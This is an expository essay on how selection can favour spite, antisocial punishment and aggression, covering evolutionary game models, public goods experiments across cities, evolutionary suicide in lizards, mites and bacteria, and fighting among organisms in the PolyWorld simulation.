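Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, analysed a family of games with quadratic payoffs like these and found that spiteful preferences were stable for a large set of parameters. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, explain why even a small bias can be an advantage. A slightly biased player chooses an action close to the best one, so the error barely lowers the player's payoff, while the opponent's reaction to the bias can raise it much more. If the spiteful person in the lake example gives the other's loss a weight of only 0.1, the preference lowers the spiteful person's payoff by 0.04 when it is secret and raises it by about 0.48 when it is known. It would therefore be an advantage even if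 others recognised it in only 8% of meetings.

*What to maximize if you must* (2007), a companion paper, extends this to almost every game and almost every kind of bias. Some amount of the bias benefits the player who has it, so selection does not lead to pure payoff maximisation. The result covers optimism and altruism as well as spite, so it doesn't by itself show that selection favours aggression.

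### What if preferences are hidden?

The main objection is that an opponent can't react to a preference it doesn't know about. The secretly spiteful person in the table earns 12, while a selfish person earns 16, so secret spite would disappear from a large population. Possajennikov found that only selfish preferences are stable when players don't know each other's preferences. Heifetz and colleagues report that Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) showed that with hidden preferences, a stable population must play an equilibrium of the material game, which in the lake example means 4 hours each.

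The example with visible preferences has a problem too, because spite is stable in it only if some mutants are left out. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed that if preferences are visible and any preference can arise, a stable outcome has to be efficient, and everyone fishing for 4.5 hours is inefficient. Mutants could invade by doing the same as everyone else when they meet the spiteful majority, but fishing for only 3 hours each when they recognise one another. They would earn 13.5 from the majority and 18 from each other, so they would spread. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* considers whether simpler preferences could survive because conditional ones like these are more costly to maintain.

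The case for spiteful preferences is therefore strongest when others can recognise them at least sometimes and more sophisticated alternatives are rare. Heifetz and colleagues obtained stable biases when players saw each other's preferences in only some meetings, and also when players had to give up some of their payoff to signal them. Preferences would presumably lose their effect if they were easy to fake, as displays of anger do.

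Secrecy matters less in a very small population. If the two people in the lake example were the only competitors, the secretly spiteful one would earn 12 to the other's 8 and leave more copies. The harm alone would be enough to create this advantage, even if the victim didn't know why it happened.

### When selection favours altruism instead

Visible altruism can also change how others behave. Helmut Bester and Werner Güth found in 1998 that altruistic preferences could be stable when each player's effort benefits the other. Friedel Bolle and Possajennikov extended their model in 2000 to explain spite when each player's effort harms the other.

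A formula by Heifetz and colleagues suggests a more exact condition. When players can have preferences about each other's payoffs, it implies that altruism evolves if more effort by one player makes extra effort more worthwhile for the other, and that spite evolves if it makes extra effort less worthwhile. In the lake, more fishing by one person leaves less for the other to catch, so a threat to overfish makes the other cut back. In a joint project, one person's effort may make the other's work more productive, so a reputation for generosity encourages the other to do more.

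Suppose each partner's payoff is their own hours × (4 − own hours + the other's hours), a form Duersch and colleagues use for relationships in which both sides benefit from effort. Two selfish partners work 4 hours each and earn 16. If one partner is openly altruistic and values the other's payoff at 60% of their own, the altruist works 6 hours and the selfish partner responds by working 5. The altruist earns 18 and the selfish partner earns 25. In a large population of selfish people who average 16, this altruism spreads because the altruist earns more than that average, even though the altruist's partner gains more.

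If these two partners were the whole population, the altruist would lose by 18 to 25. Selection would then favour working only 2 hours, which leaves each partner with 8. A partner who cuts back from 4 hours to 2 while the other keeps working 4 earns 12 to the other's 8. The same joint project can therefore favour generosity or withholding help, depending on whether the partners compete mainly with each other or with a wider population.

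Altruism and spite can also evolve together when groups compete. Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict*, applied Schaffer's definition to a conflict between two groups and found that altruism towards members of one's own group could be stable alongside spite towards the other.

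## Why would selection favour punishing cooperators?

Costly punishment of people who exploit others can support cooperation, so many researchers have treated a willingness to punish as part of the explanation for human cooperation. But some people pay to punish those who cooperated. Researchers call this antisocial punishment, and for a long time most evolutionary models left it out because it seemed to make no sense.

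### Contributing, free-riding and staying out

Most of this research uses the public goods game. Each member of a group decides whether to pay into a common fund. The fund is multiplied by a fixed factor and split equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. Suppose five players can contribute 1 each and the fund triples. If everyone contributes, each gains 2. If one player defects by contributing nothing, everyone receives 2.4, so the defector gains 2.4 and the contributors gain 1.4. Each contribution of 1 returns only 0.6 to the player who made it, so a selfish player contributes nothing, and if all five players are selfish, they all gain 0.

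If each player can now pay 0.3 to fine another player 1, a lone defector among four punishing cooperators ends up with 2.4 − 4 = −1.6, and each punisher gets 1.1. But a cooperator who left the punishing to others would get 1.4, so players can free-ride on punishment too. Punishers also have trouble spreading when they are rare, because a single punisher among four defectors gets −1.6, while each defector gets −0.4.

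Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, found that punishers can get started if players are allowed to stay out of the game. Players who stay out, called loners, take a safe payoff (1 in this model) that is more than players earn when nobody contributes and less than they earn when everybody does. Without punishment, cooperators, defectors and loners replace one another in a cycle. Defectors spread among cooperators until the fund is empty and loners do better. Once loners are common, the few remaining players form small groups. If only two players share a tripled fund, each contribution returns 1.5 times its value to the player who made it, so cooperators spread again.

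Small groups also contain few defectors to punish, which gives punishing cooperators a chance to spread. In a model population of 100 where new strategies rarely appeared, almost everyone used the same strategy at any given time. Punishing cooperators predominated 72% of the time, cooperators that didn't punish 14%, loners 9% and defectors 5%. When everyone had to take part, defectors predominated essentially all the time. Hauert and colleagues concluded that the freedom to stay out helps punishment evolve, though only cooperators could punish in their model.

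### Experiments in sixteen cities

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities play the same game for real money. Players in groups of four received 20 tokens each per round, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member. Each member therefore earned 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 20 if no one contributed. The same groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the punishment rounds, a player could spend up to 10 tokens punishing each of the others, and each token spent took 3 from the punished player. Players saw what the others had contributed but never learned who had punished them.

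The researchers counted punishment as antisocial if the victim had contributed at least as much as the punisher. This definition includes punishing people who gave little, as long as the punisher gave no more than the victim. Punishment of free riders varied only modestly between cities, but antisocial punishment varied enormously. The table shows average contributions out of 20 in seven of the cities, ordered from least to most antisocial punishment.

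| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Contributions rose less in cities with more antisocial punishment.

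This doesn't prove that antisocial punishment prevented the improvement. In cities where it later became common, players contributed less even in the first punishment round, before anyone could punish, so local expectations may have both lowered contributions and encouraged antisocial punishment. But groups with more antisocial punishment also contributed less than other groups in the same city, even when they had started at the same level, which suggests that the punishment was partly responsible for the lower contributions.

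Revenge explains only part of the behaviour. Players who had just been punished tended to punish antisocially in the next round, but Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, reanalysed the first round, when there was nothing to avenge. In five cities they found no significant difference between how often players punished those who had given less and those who had given as much or more.

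Another possible explanation, that players want to maximise their relative payoff, doesn't fit the token amounts in the experiment well. A player who spends 1 token to take 3 from one of three others lowers the others' average by exactly 1, so the punisher gains relative to the victim but not relative to that average.

Herrmann and colleagues also found that antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in those where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare-dodging. These links may explain why cities differ, but not how a tendency to punish cooperators could have evolved.

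### What happens when every type can punish

Rand and Nowak extended the game with loners to let every type punish every other. A strategy specifies whether to cooperate, defect or stay out, and whether to punish each of the three types. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies, compared with four in the earlier model.

Punishment protected whichever type was already established. Each type in the cycle can punish the type that would otherwise replace it, and so avoid being replaced. The last column of the table gives the average share of time that the population spent in each protected state, across 100,000 randomly chosen sets of payoffs.

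| Established type | Would-be replacement | Protective punishment | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | Defectors | Punish defectors | 30% |
| Defectors | Loners | Punish loners | 28% |
| Loners | Cooperators | Punish cooperators | 31% |

This protection can be strong, as the payoffs from the five-player example show. Suppose one cooperator appears among 99 loners. It finds no one to play with, so it gets the loner's payoff of 1. If the loners don't punish, it does as well as they do. If a second cooperator then appears, the two earn 2 each whenever they meet. But if the loners punish cooperators, the four in the first cooperator's group fine it 1 each, leaving it with −3. Few of the 99 loners are in that group, so punishing lowers their average payoff only from 1 to about 0.99.

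The habit of punishing cooperators can spread among loners by chance, because when there are no cooperators, a loner that would punish them earns the same as one that wouldn't. Retaliator and Mouse likewise earn the same when there are no attackers. The habit can also disappear by chance, and then cooperators invade and the cycle resumes.

Averaged over the same 100,000 sets of payoffs, the population divided its time like this:

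| Strategies allowed | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| Only cooperators punish, and only defectors | 87% | 6% | 8% |
| All 24 strategies | 34% | 30% | 37% |

The benefit of punishment disappears once every type can use it. Cooperation stayed below 50% in more than 98% of the payoff sets. When fines are heavy, all three types resist replacement about equally well, so chance largely determines which one holds the population, and each holds it roughly a third of the time. The few cases with high cooperation combined a productive common fund with very weak punishment. Where cooperators held the population more than 65% of the time, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 overall.

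About four fifths of the antisocial punishment came from loners. Loners that punish cooperators were about six times as common as loners that don't, while most defectors did not punish cooperators. This makes sense because defectors exploit cooperators, whereas loners risk being replaced by cooperators. When Rand and Nowak removed the option to stay out of the game, however, defectors that punish cooperators became the most common type.

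Rand and Nowak describe such punishment as self-interested, which is true of the strategy but not of each individual that uses it. A loner would earn slightly more by leaving the punishing to others, so the benefit goes to other loners with the same strategy, which brings the behaviour close to evolutionary spite. Such free-riding hardly matters in the main calculation, because new strategies appear so rarely that at most two are present at once. When Rand and Nowak simulated more frequent mutation, with one new strategy in every hundred updates, the share of individuals that punish cooperators fell from 40% to 25%, while cooperation stayed at 34%.

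Two online experiments tested whether people who prefer to stay out behave like the loners in the model. In the first, 73 people could either play a public goods game with 40 cents each or take a fixed 50 cents. Everyone then had to play a game, in which those who had chosen the fixed payment contributed about 20 cents and the others about 31.

In the second experiment, 196 people made the same choice and then played a compulsory game with punishment. The quarter who had opted out spent about twice as much as the rest on punishing people who contributed at least as much as they did. Both results fit the model's predictions, but they don't show that selection produced the behaviour. Distrust of strangers, for example, might lead people both to avoid the game and to punish freely, and Rand and Nowak accept that other explanations are possible.

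The problem also arises among neighbours. Hauser, Nowak and Rand, in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, summarise a 2010 study by Rand, Armao, Nakamaru and Ohtsuki. Players of a Prisoner's Dilemma occupied a grid, and those with low payoffs were more likely to die. When defectors could punish cooperators, cooperators could no longer invade. Harming a neighbour is especially useful when low payoffs make death more likely, because the neighbour's death opens a place that the punisher's strategy may fill.

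### If loners can't punish

Since loners do most of the antisocial punishment, the result may depend on whether they can punish. García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, proposed that only participants in the game should be able to punish or be punished. Selection then favours cooperation again, provided that new strategies rarely arise. Loners can now invade a population of defectors, and cooperators can invade a population of loners. Cooperators can still keep defectors out, so the cycle tends to stop at cooperation.

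Hauser and colleagues tested this version with frequent mutation, which they take to represent people who often experiment or make mistakes, and cooperation lost its advantage. Mutation keeps producing players that punish cooperators as well as players that punish defectors, so all participants suffer fines while loners avoid them. Heavier fines then make staying out more attractive. In the version where everyone can punish, frequent mutation makes the two kinds of punishment cancel out, and cooperation does no better than without punishment.

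Whether loners can punish depends on whether they leave the group or only stay out of its joint work. Someone who moves away can't fine those who remain. But Hauert and colleagues had in mind people who gather mushrooms while others hunt together, and these people still live alongside the hunters and so could punish them. García and Traulsen's version suits groups that people can leave, while Rand and Nowak's suits groups where people stay but decline to help.

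### If reputations are known

In all these models, a player decides whether to cooperate without knowing who will punish. Hilbe and Traulsen (2012), in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders*, removed this restriction in a two-player game. A donor can help a recipient by giving up some of its own payoff, and the recipient can then punish the donor. With some probability, the donor already knows the recipient's habits from experience or gossip. Some donors are opportunists that help a recipient only if they know it punishes donors who refuse.

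Suppose help is worth 4 to the recipient, punishing costs it 1, and donors refuse unless they know that refusal will bring a fine. Let λ be the chance that the donor knows. A recipient that punishes refusal receives help worth 4 with probability λ, and otherwise gets no help and pays 1 to punish. It gains on average if 4λ is greater than 1 − λ, that is, if λ is above 20%. In general, for large populations, the threshold is

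λ > cost of punishing / (cost of punishing + value of help)

Above this level, recipients in the simulations almost immediately started punishing only those who refused to help, and cooperation followed. A reputation for punishing helpers is useless because it gives no one a reason to help. Punishment of defectors survived even when defectors always retaliated and the punisher lost as much as its victim.

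When donors knew nothing about their recipients, neither cooperation nor the punishment of defectors evolved. Antisocial punishment could then become common by chance, because antisocial punishers lost nothing when there were no cooperators to punish. Hilbe and Traulsen suspect that the antisocial punishment in Rand and Nowak's model also depends on anonymity. They also found that spite towards everyone requires anonymity, small populations and punishment that takes little from the punisher, and pointed out that many laboratory experiments have all three. Such experiments may therefore exaggerate how spiteful people are in daily life. That caution applies to the sixteen-city study, but anonymity can't explain why Muscat and Boston differed so much under identical rules.

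Reputation also works less well in large groups, where the threshold is higher. This may be one reason large societies rely on central institutions for punishment.

### If people pool their punishment

García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, modelled institutions that players fund before the game begins. A player can support an institution that fines defectors, one that fines cooperators, both or neither. If players can see which institutions exist, they can make their behaviour depend on them, which gives 65 strategies, including staying out of the game.

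When players couldn't see the institutions, allowing antisocial institutions reduced cooperation by about 6%. When they could, antisocial institutions never became common. The population settled into a mixture of supporters, who pay for an institution that fines defectors, and opportunists, who cooperate only when someone else has paid for one.

With full cooperation worth 2 and support costing 0.7, a supporter always earns 1.3. An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of the other four group members is a supporter, and 0 otherwise. If x is the share of opportunists, the two types do equally well when

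2(1 − x⁴) = 1.3

This makes x, the share of opportunists, about 77%. The remaining 23%, the supporters, are enough to establish an institution in 73% of groups, and everyone in those groups cooperates. If supporters become rarer, opportunists are more often in groups without an institution and earn less than supporters, so supporters spread until the mixture returns to these proportions.

A lone supporter of the antisocial institution can't invade, because it saves the contribution of 1 by defecting but the existing institution fines it at least 1.5. This result assumes that institutions do what their founders intended, and García and Traulsen note that corruption could change the outcome.

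Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, used a different kind of fund, in which contributions to punishment also grow by some factor and part of the money goes to fining members of one's own type who don't pay in. Everyone takes part, and players can't respond to a fund's existence. No punishment evolves if the punishment funds grow little. If they grow a lot, cooperators that punish defectors take over when the public good is productive, and defectors that punish cooperators take over when it isn't. Very cheap punishment also favours these defectors.

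On a grid where players interact with their neighbours, cooperative punishers could take over even when the public good was much less productive. The 2010 grid study had a contrasting result, so interacting with neighbours doesn't by itself determine which kind of punishment wins. The two models also differ in how players punish and how they replace one another, and either difference might affect which kind wins.

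Experiments with people also suggest that the type of public good matters. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran experiments in Southern Europe, where earlier studies had found a lot of antisocial punishment. Antisocial punishment again undermined cooperation in the standard game. But when the group's result depended on its smallest contribution, the option to punish raised contributions substantially, and people used it less.

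*The social benefits of "anti-social" punishment* reports that punishing cooperators can sustain cooperation when conditional cooperators punish those who cooperate with everyone. This could work because cooperating with everyone also rewards defectors.

### Penalising those who defend institutions

*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) applies similar reasoning to politics. Disruptors break democratic norms, for example by packing a court with loyalists, and defenders confront them. A third group, the non-punishing public, tolerates the disruptors but penalises the defenders for causing conflict. Topaz compares this public to the loners that punish contributors, but unlike ordinary loners, which lose to cooperators, the public beats defenders even when only those two groups are present.

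Topaz assumes that defenders beat disruptors, the public beats defenders and disruptors beat the public. The result depends on how fast each strategy grows or shrinks when it is rare. If the product of the three rates of decline exceeds the product of the three rates of growth, the population cycles endlessly, with disruptors returning in every round and each period of dominance lasting longer than the last. With every rate of decline at 2 and every rate of growth at 1, the periods eventually become about eight times as long with each round. If the rates of growth have the larger product, all three strategies settle into a stable mixture. Either way, disruptors survive even though defenders would beat them in a direct contest.

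In another version, the public can also spread among disruptors, and these two groups may then coexist and drive out the defenders. Suppose rare defenders grow at rate 1 among disruptors and shrink at rate 1 among the public, while rare disruptors grow at rate 1 among the public. Defenders then disappear if the public grows among disruptors at a rate of at least 0.5, which is half the defenders' rate.

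Topaz assumed these payoffs instead of measuring them, and the evidence for the third strategy is indirect. In survey experiments that Topaz cites, candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 12 percentage points of the vote, but only about 3.5 in the most realistic match-ups. Other studies found that extreme protest tactics reduce support for a cause. The model requires that the people who excuse norm-breaking also penalise those who confront it, but no one has tested whether they do. The model also requires defenders to be at a disadvantage even when there are no disruptors to confront, perhaps because vigilance takes continual effort. In a finite population, the cycle stops once a strategy dies out, unless someone takes it up again.

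## Can competition drive a whole population to extinction?

Most of the models so far track each strategy's share of the population, not the population's size. In the first example, Raiders took over even though the average payoff fell from 3 to 1. Suppose an animal needs a payoff of 2 to replace itself. Once Raiders pass 62% of the population, the average payoff is below 2 and the population shrinks. Raiders still earn more than Peacefuls, so their share keeps rising. Between 62% and 75%, the number of Raiders grows while the total population declines. In the end every animal is a Raider and earns 1, which is too little to replace itself.

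Biologists call this evolutionary suicide, the extinction of a population caused by a trait that selection favoured in its individual members. Selection for the trait continues even when the population is in danger, because it depends only on how well individuals do relative to others alive at the same time. An animal that competed less would bear the whole loss itself but share any benefit with all its competitors.

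### A worked collapse

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Let n be the size of a population in thousands, and x its members' average investment in fighting. The growth rate per animal is

4n/(1 + n) − n − 0.2 − 0.1x

The first term increases with n because these animals do better when more of them are around, perhaps since they find mates more easily. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. The second term is the harm from crowding, 0.2 is a fixed death rate, and 0.1x is the loss from fighting.

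An animal that invests more than average also takes resources from the others, which adds 0.3 to its growth rate for each unit above the average. Since each extra unit lowers its growth rate by only 0.1, the animal gains 0.2 overall. This is true however high x already is, so x always rises. But when all the animals invest more, none is above average, and each loses 0.1 per extra unit.

| Average investment (x) | Stable population (thousands) | Size below which it dies out (thousands) |
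|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.73 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 2.12 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 1.74 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Above 8 | None | Any size |

At x = 7, the population is still more than half its original size. At x = 8, the stable size equals the danger level. Just above x = 8, the growth rate is negative at every size, so the population falls from about 1,000 to zero without any further increase in fighting.

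A peaceful mutant can't rescue the population. At x = 8, an animal that didn't fight would save 0.8 but lose 2.4 to its rivals, so its descendants would disappear even faster than the rest.

### Why a gradual decline usually stops

Gyllenberg and Parvinen examined when selection can push a population past such a point in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide* (2001). For a wide class of models, evolutionary suicide requires an abrupt collapse, as in the table, and can't happen if the population would shrink smoothly to zero as the trait increased.

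When a population shrinks gradually towards zero, its members have hardly any rivals left to beat. Winning fights then brings almost no benefit, but weapons are just as much of a burden, so selection favours less fighting before the population disappears. Before an abrupt collapse, by contrast, the population is still large and fighting is worthwhile.

In a variation on the illustration without the Allee effect, the growth rate is 1 − n − 0.1x, so the stable population shrinks smoothly as x rises and reaches zero at x = 10. The private gain is 0.3n instead of 0.3, since there is less to take when rivals are few. Extra fighting is then worthwhile only while 0.3n is greater than 0.1, so investment stops rising at about x = 6.7, with a third of the original population left.

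In the first version, the population still collapses if the gain is 0.3n. Before the collapse, the stable population never falls below 1, so the gain is at least 0.3. Selection starts to act against fighting only after n has fallen below a third, and a population that small can't grow unless x is below about 4.7.

Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, found an exception to the rule. The proof assumes that a rare mutant's growth rate is still well defined when the population has reached zero. That assumption fails if individuals keep meeting at the same rate however few are left. Their main example is a sexually transmitted infection, because hosts look for mates even when mates are scarce. A more infectious strain keeps its advantage over other strains while the hosts decline, so selection can reduce both the hosts and the infection smoothly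 to zero.

The fixed gain of 0.3 in the first illustration violates the same assumption. With that gain, the population without an Allee effect would also die out. Fights over mates in nature might resemble this case if males keep seeking out the few remaining females.

### Weapons without limit

In 1994, Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams modelled competition in which the larger or better-armed animal tends to win. Kisdi (1999), in *Evolutionary Branching under Asymmetric Competition*, describes two ways this can cause extinction. Size or weaponry may increase without limit while the population approaches zero, or it may stop evolving when the population is so small that a run of bad luck or a bad season could wipe it out.

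In Kisdi's own model, weapons keep getting larger as long as the proportional loss in growth rate from a slightly larger weapon is less than the competitive advantage it brings. Suppose the advantage is 30% per unit of weaponry. If each unit reduces the remaining growth rate by about 10%, the advantage always exceeds the loss, so weapons keep getting larger and the population halves with roughly every seven units. If each unit instead removes a tenth of the original growth rate, the proportional loss rises from 10% to 30% by the time weaponry reaches 6.7 units, and evolution stops there.

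The runaway case doesn't contradict Gyllenberg and Parvinen's result, because the population in the equations gets close to zero but never reaches it. But real populations consist of whole animals and can die out when their numbers get that low, so the result gives less assurance against extinction in practice than in theory.

Aggression is only one possible cause of evolutionary suicide. Vitale and Kisdi (2018) discuss another model by Matsuda and Abrams, in which a fixed number of predators hunt prey. Each predator can eat only a limited amount, so the risk to each prey animal rises as prey become scarcer. Selection can then make the prey so cautious that they eat too little to sustain their population.

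### Aggressive males in lizards and mites

Le Galliard, Fitze and colleagues (2005), in *Sex ratio bias, male aggression, and population collapse in lizards*, tested whether male aggression can shrink a population. They put about 73 common lizards of all ages, including 18 adults, in each of 12 outdoor enclosures measuring 10 metres by 10. Males of this species bite females during mating. The researchers varied the sex ratio among the adults and counted the lizards a year later.

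| | Mostly male enclosures | Mostly female enclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Adults at the start | 14 males, 4 females | 4 males, 14 females |
| Population after one year | 35 | 118 |
| Mating scars per female | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Injured share of a female's back | 16% | 6% |

Having fewer females to breed explains part of the difference in numbers. But among many males, yearling and adult females were also much more likely to die, and females produced about two fewer hatchlings each. The additional deaths came after winter, during the mating season, and females grew equally well in both kinds of enclosure. Both findings suggest that male attacks mattered more than competition for food.

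Males died no more often when there were many of them, so their share of the population in the mostly male enclosures rose from 57% to 81% in a year, which exposed the remaining females to even more attacks. Le Galliard and colleagues then projected the populations forward. Compared with a model that did not distinguish the sexes, the risk of extinction grew about twice as fast with two sexes but no aggression, and about ten times as fast when aggression was included.

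This is good evidence that behaviour which benefits individual males can endanger a population. It doesn't demonstrate evolutionary suicide, because the researchers set the sex ratio themselves and aggression did not evolve during the experiment. *Sex Ratio Bias Triggers Demographic Suicide in a Dense Tortoise Population* describes a possible case in the wild, and attributes the population's path towards extinction to a skewed sex ratio and coercive mating.

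Pandey, Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual Selection Associated With an Aggressive Male Phenotype Reduces Population Size*, varied the type of male instead. Some male soil mites, called fighters, have thickened legs that they use to kill rivals, while others, called scramblers, lack these weapons. The researchers kept 16 populations and repeatedly replaced males so that each had only one type of male. Populations with fighters were about 52% smaller than those with scramblers.

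The researchers then heated all the populations to 40°C for 90 hours. Large populations with fighters lost about 40% of their adults, while large populations with scramblers lost less than 1%. Small populations of both types lost about 42%. Over the next 12 days, females in the populations with fighters laid about twice as many eggs, probably because each had more food, but these populations still recovered less completely.

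The experiment may exaggerate the harm, because the added fighters were better fed and larger than the males they replaced. Pandey and colleagues also cite studies in which competition for mates made populations more likely to persist, so the effect of aggressive males on extinction varies. Such competition may help populations by removing harmful mutations.

### Bacteria that destroy their own populations

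Selection can work much faster in bacteria. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority become hardy spores, and many of the others die. Some mutants, known as cheaters, produce few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal cells. They spread within a mixed group, but the more common they become, the fewer spores the group produces.

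In 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer put mixtures of cheaters and normal bacteria through repeated cycles of starvation and regrowth. Some cheaters persisted without much effect on the population's size, some died out while the normal bacteria survived, and some made the whole population collapse. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024) reports that cheaters have repeatedly spread rapidly in laboratory experiments, and that in some cases populations crashed or even went extinct.

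These experiments come closer to evolutionary suicide than the lizard study, because the harmful type spread by selection before the population collapsed. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, studied something closer to fighting than cheating is. They took nine strains that each produced spores well alone and mixed them in every possible pair. In most mixtures, the two strains harmed each other and total spore production fell, sometimes to zero. The strains came from distant places, so the experiment doesn't show that selection within a single population would produce such destructive behaviour.

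Abrupt collapses occur in experiments with yeast as well as in mathematical models. *Feedback between population and evolutionary dynamics determines the fate of social microbial populations* (2013) describes yeast that cooperate to break down sugar. Even without cheaters, a population either collapsed quickly or settled at a stable size, depending on how many cells it started with.

### What keeps populations from collapsing

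The simplest protection is a private cost that rises as fighting increases. Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues (2007), in *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*, modelled animals that divide their energy between fighting and reproduction. If the population puts a share z of its energy into fighting, a mutant that puts in z′ has a competitive advantage of

(z′/z)^a × (1 − cz′)

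where a is the incentive to fight and c is the private cost. If c is zero, it is always better to fight more than the others, and the population collapses. Otherwise, fighting stops increasing at z = a/(c(1 + a)). With a = 0.1 and c = 1, animals put about 9% of their energy into fighting, and the population is about 9% smaller than it would be without any.

That small reduction can still be fatal if another species competes for the same food. In the model, a rival species that didn't fight drove the first species extinct before the first species' fighting had reached 9%. Rankin and colleagues then simulated communities of many evolving species. Extinctions roughly halved the median incentive to fight among the survivors when species evolved in isolation, and adding competition between species roughly halved it again.

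Competition between species therefore makes aggressive species more likely to go extinct, but leaves a less aggressive community. Competition between groups of one species can have a similar effect if peaceful groups replace those that collapse. This requires limited dispersal between groups, because otherwise aggressive migrants could spread through every group before the first one collapsed.

Limited dispersal also keeps relatives together, which reduces an individual's gain from aggression. In the first illustration, suppose a fraction r of the animals around an aggressive individual share its extra investment. The individual then exceeds the local average by less, so its gain falls from 0.3 to 0.3(1 − r) per unit. Fighting stops being worthwhile only when r is above two thirds, so even full siblings (r = one half) would keep escalating. Relatives that stay together may also compete with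 each other for space, which would weaken the protection further.

Kisdi notes that much smaller mutants can invade a population of large, heavily armed animals because they avoid the disadvantages of being large, even though they lose fights. Small and large animals may then coexist, or the small ones may take over and weapons may start growing again. Such an invasion requires a limit on how much a loser can lose, so it can't happen in the first illustration, where an animal's losses keep increasing the further it falls behind.

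Victims can evolve defences too. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes an experiment in which *Myxococcus* bacteria evolved the ability to suppress the cheaters that had continually exploited them. But some defences may themselves be dangerous. ScienceAlert reports on a model of bacteria that use chemical signals to control when they release a shared nutrient. If there is no other food, withholding the nutrient shortens the time to extinction for both producers and cheaters. The researchers called this a possible case of evolutionary suicide.

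Rankin and colleagues leave open how often evolutionary suicide happens in nature. They suggest that the Irish elk's enormous antlers may have contributed to its extinction, but consider this far from certain.

### When spite protects the food supply

Conflict can also make a population more secure if its main danger is running out of food. *Spite, egotism, population stability, and resource conservation* (Vickery and Brown, 2009) combines a model of spite among predators with equations for the numbers of predators and prey. Spite here means risking harm to oneself to harm others. Predators that harm each other eat fewer prey. This can stabilise the numbers of both species, and the predator population may end up larger than it would be without spite.

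Changes in the food supply also affect how common spite becomes, and the predators can settle into a stable mixture of spiteful and non-spiteful types. The result depends on the assumption that conflict harms the predators without destroying any prey. In the same model, altruism among predators can have the opposite effect and make the food supply less stable.

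## What fighting appeared in simulated worlds?

In the models covered so far, theorists mostly set the payoffs for fighting in advance. In a simulated world, agents instead look for food, use up energy and run into each other, and the value of an attack depends on what the attacker gets and who else is nearby. Three worlds from the 1990s, PolyWorld, Echo and Sugarscape, all include fighting, but their designers left very different parts of it to selection.

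### PolyWorld

In *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, Yaeger (1994) wanted to find out whether complex behaviour would appear without anyone programming it. PolyWorld is a flat plane where food grows at random. Large runs had over 300 organisms, each controlled by a neural network of up to about 200 neurons. The network receives the organism's energy level, a random number and a strip of coloured pixels showing the view ahead. Seven output neurons control eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, the width of the view and the brightness of a patch on the organism's front.

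Organisms use energy for every action, neuron and connection, and replace it by eating. Each organism has two energy stores. An attack drains only the victim's health energy, and the victim dies when that reaches zero. Its body then becomes food containing whatever energy was left in the other store, so the killer may have plenty to eat.

An attacker has to overlap its victim and activate its fighting neuron strongly enough. The damage is proportional to

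activation × attacker's health energy × attacker's strength × attacker's size advantage

If the victim fights too, the same formula gives the damage it does to the attacker. Suppose two organisms have the same size and health, but one has a strength of 2 and fights at full activation, while the other has a strength of 1 and fights at half activation. The first does four times as much damage. But strength also multiplies the energy an organism uses for everything else, so the stronger one needs twice as much food for the same activity.

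Yaeger wrote the list of actions, the fight formula and the learning rule by hand, and assigned one neuron to each action. Genes determined each organism's size, strength and top speed, and the layout of its neural network. Selection could therefore change how readily organisms fought and what triggered it. Until births kept up with deaths, the computer added new organisms, often the offspring of those with the highest scores. Organisms scored points for eating, mating, moving, living out their lifespan and having energy left when they died, but not for fighting. Once the population could sustain itself, the scores had no effect.

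Some types of behaviour recurred across runs. "Frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate. "Edge runners" circled the edge of the world, where they found mates and the bodies of other runners. "Indolent cannibals" stayed near their parents and offspring, and mated with, fought, killed and ate one another.

Yaeger tested whether the cannibals depended on killing for food by removing the food that dead bodies normally leave. Colonies of the same kind still evolved, so he concluded that their main advantage was having mates close by, not having bodies to eat. The colonies had been most common in early versions of the simulation where parents didn't give up energy to their offspring, so every birth added energy to the colony. After Yaeger changed this, they appeared only occasionally, near corners where organisms that steered badly got stuck. The test without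 food from bodies is the best evidence about aggression in Yaeger's study, though he didn't report whether the organisms fought less when killing yielded no food.

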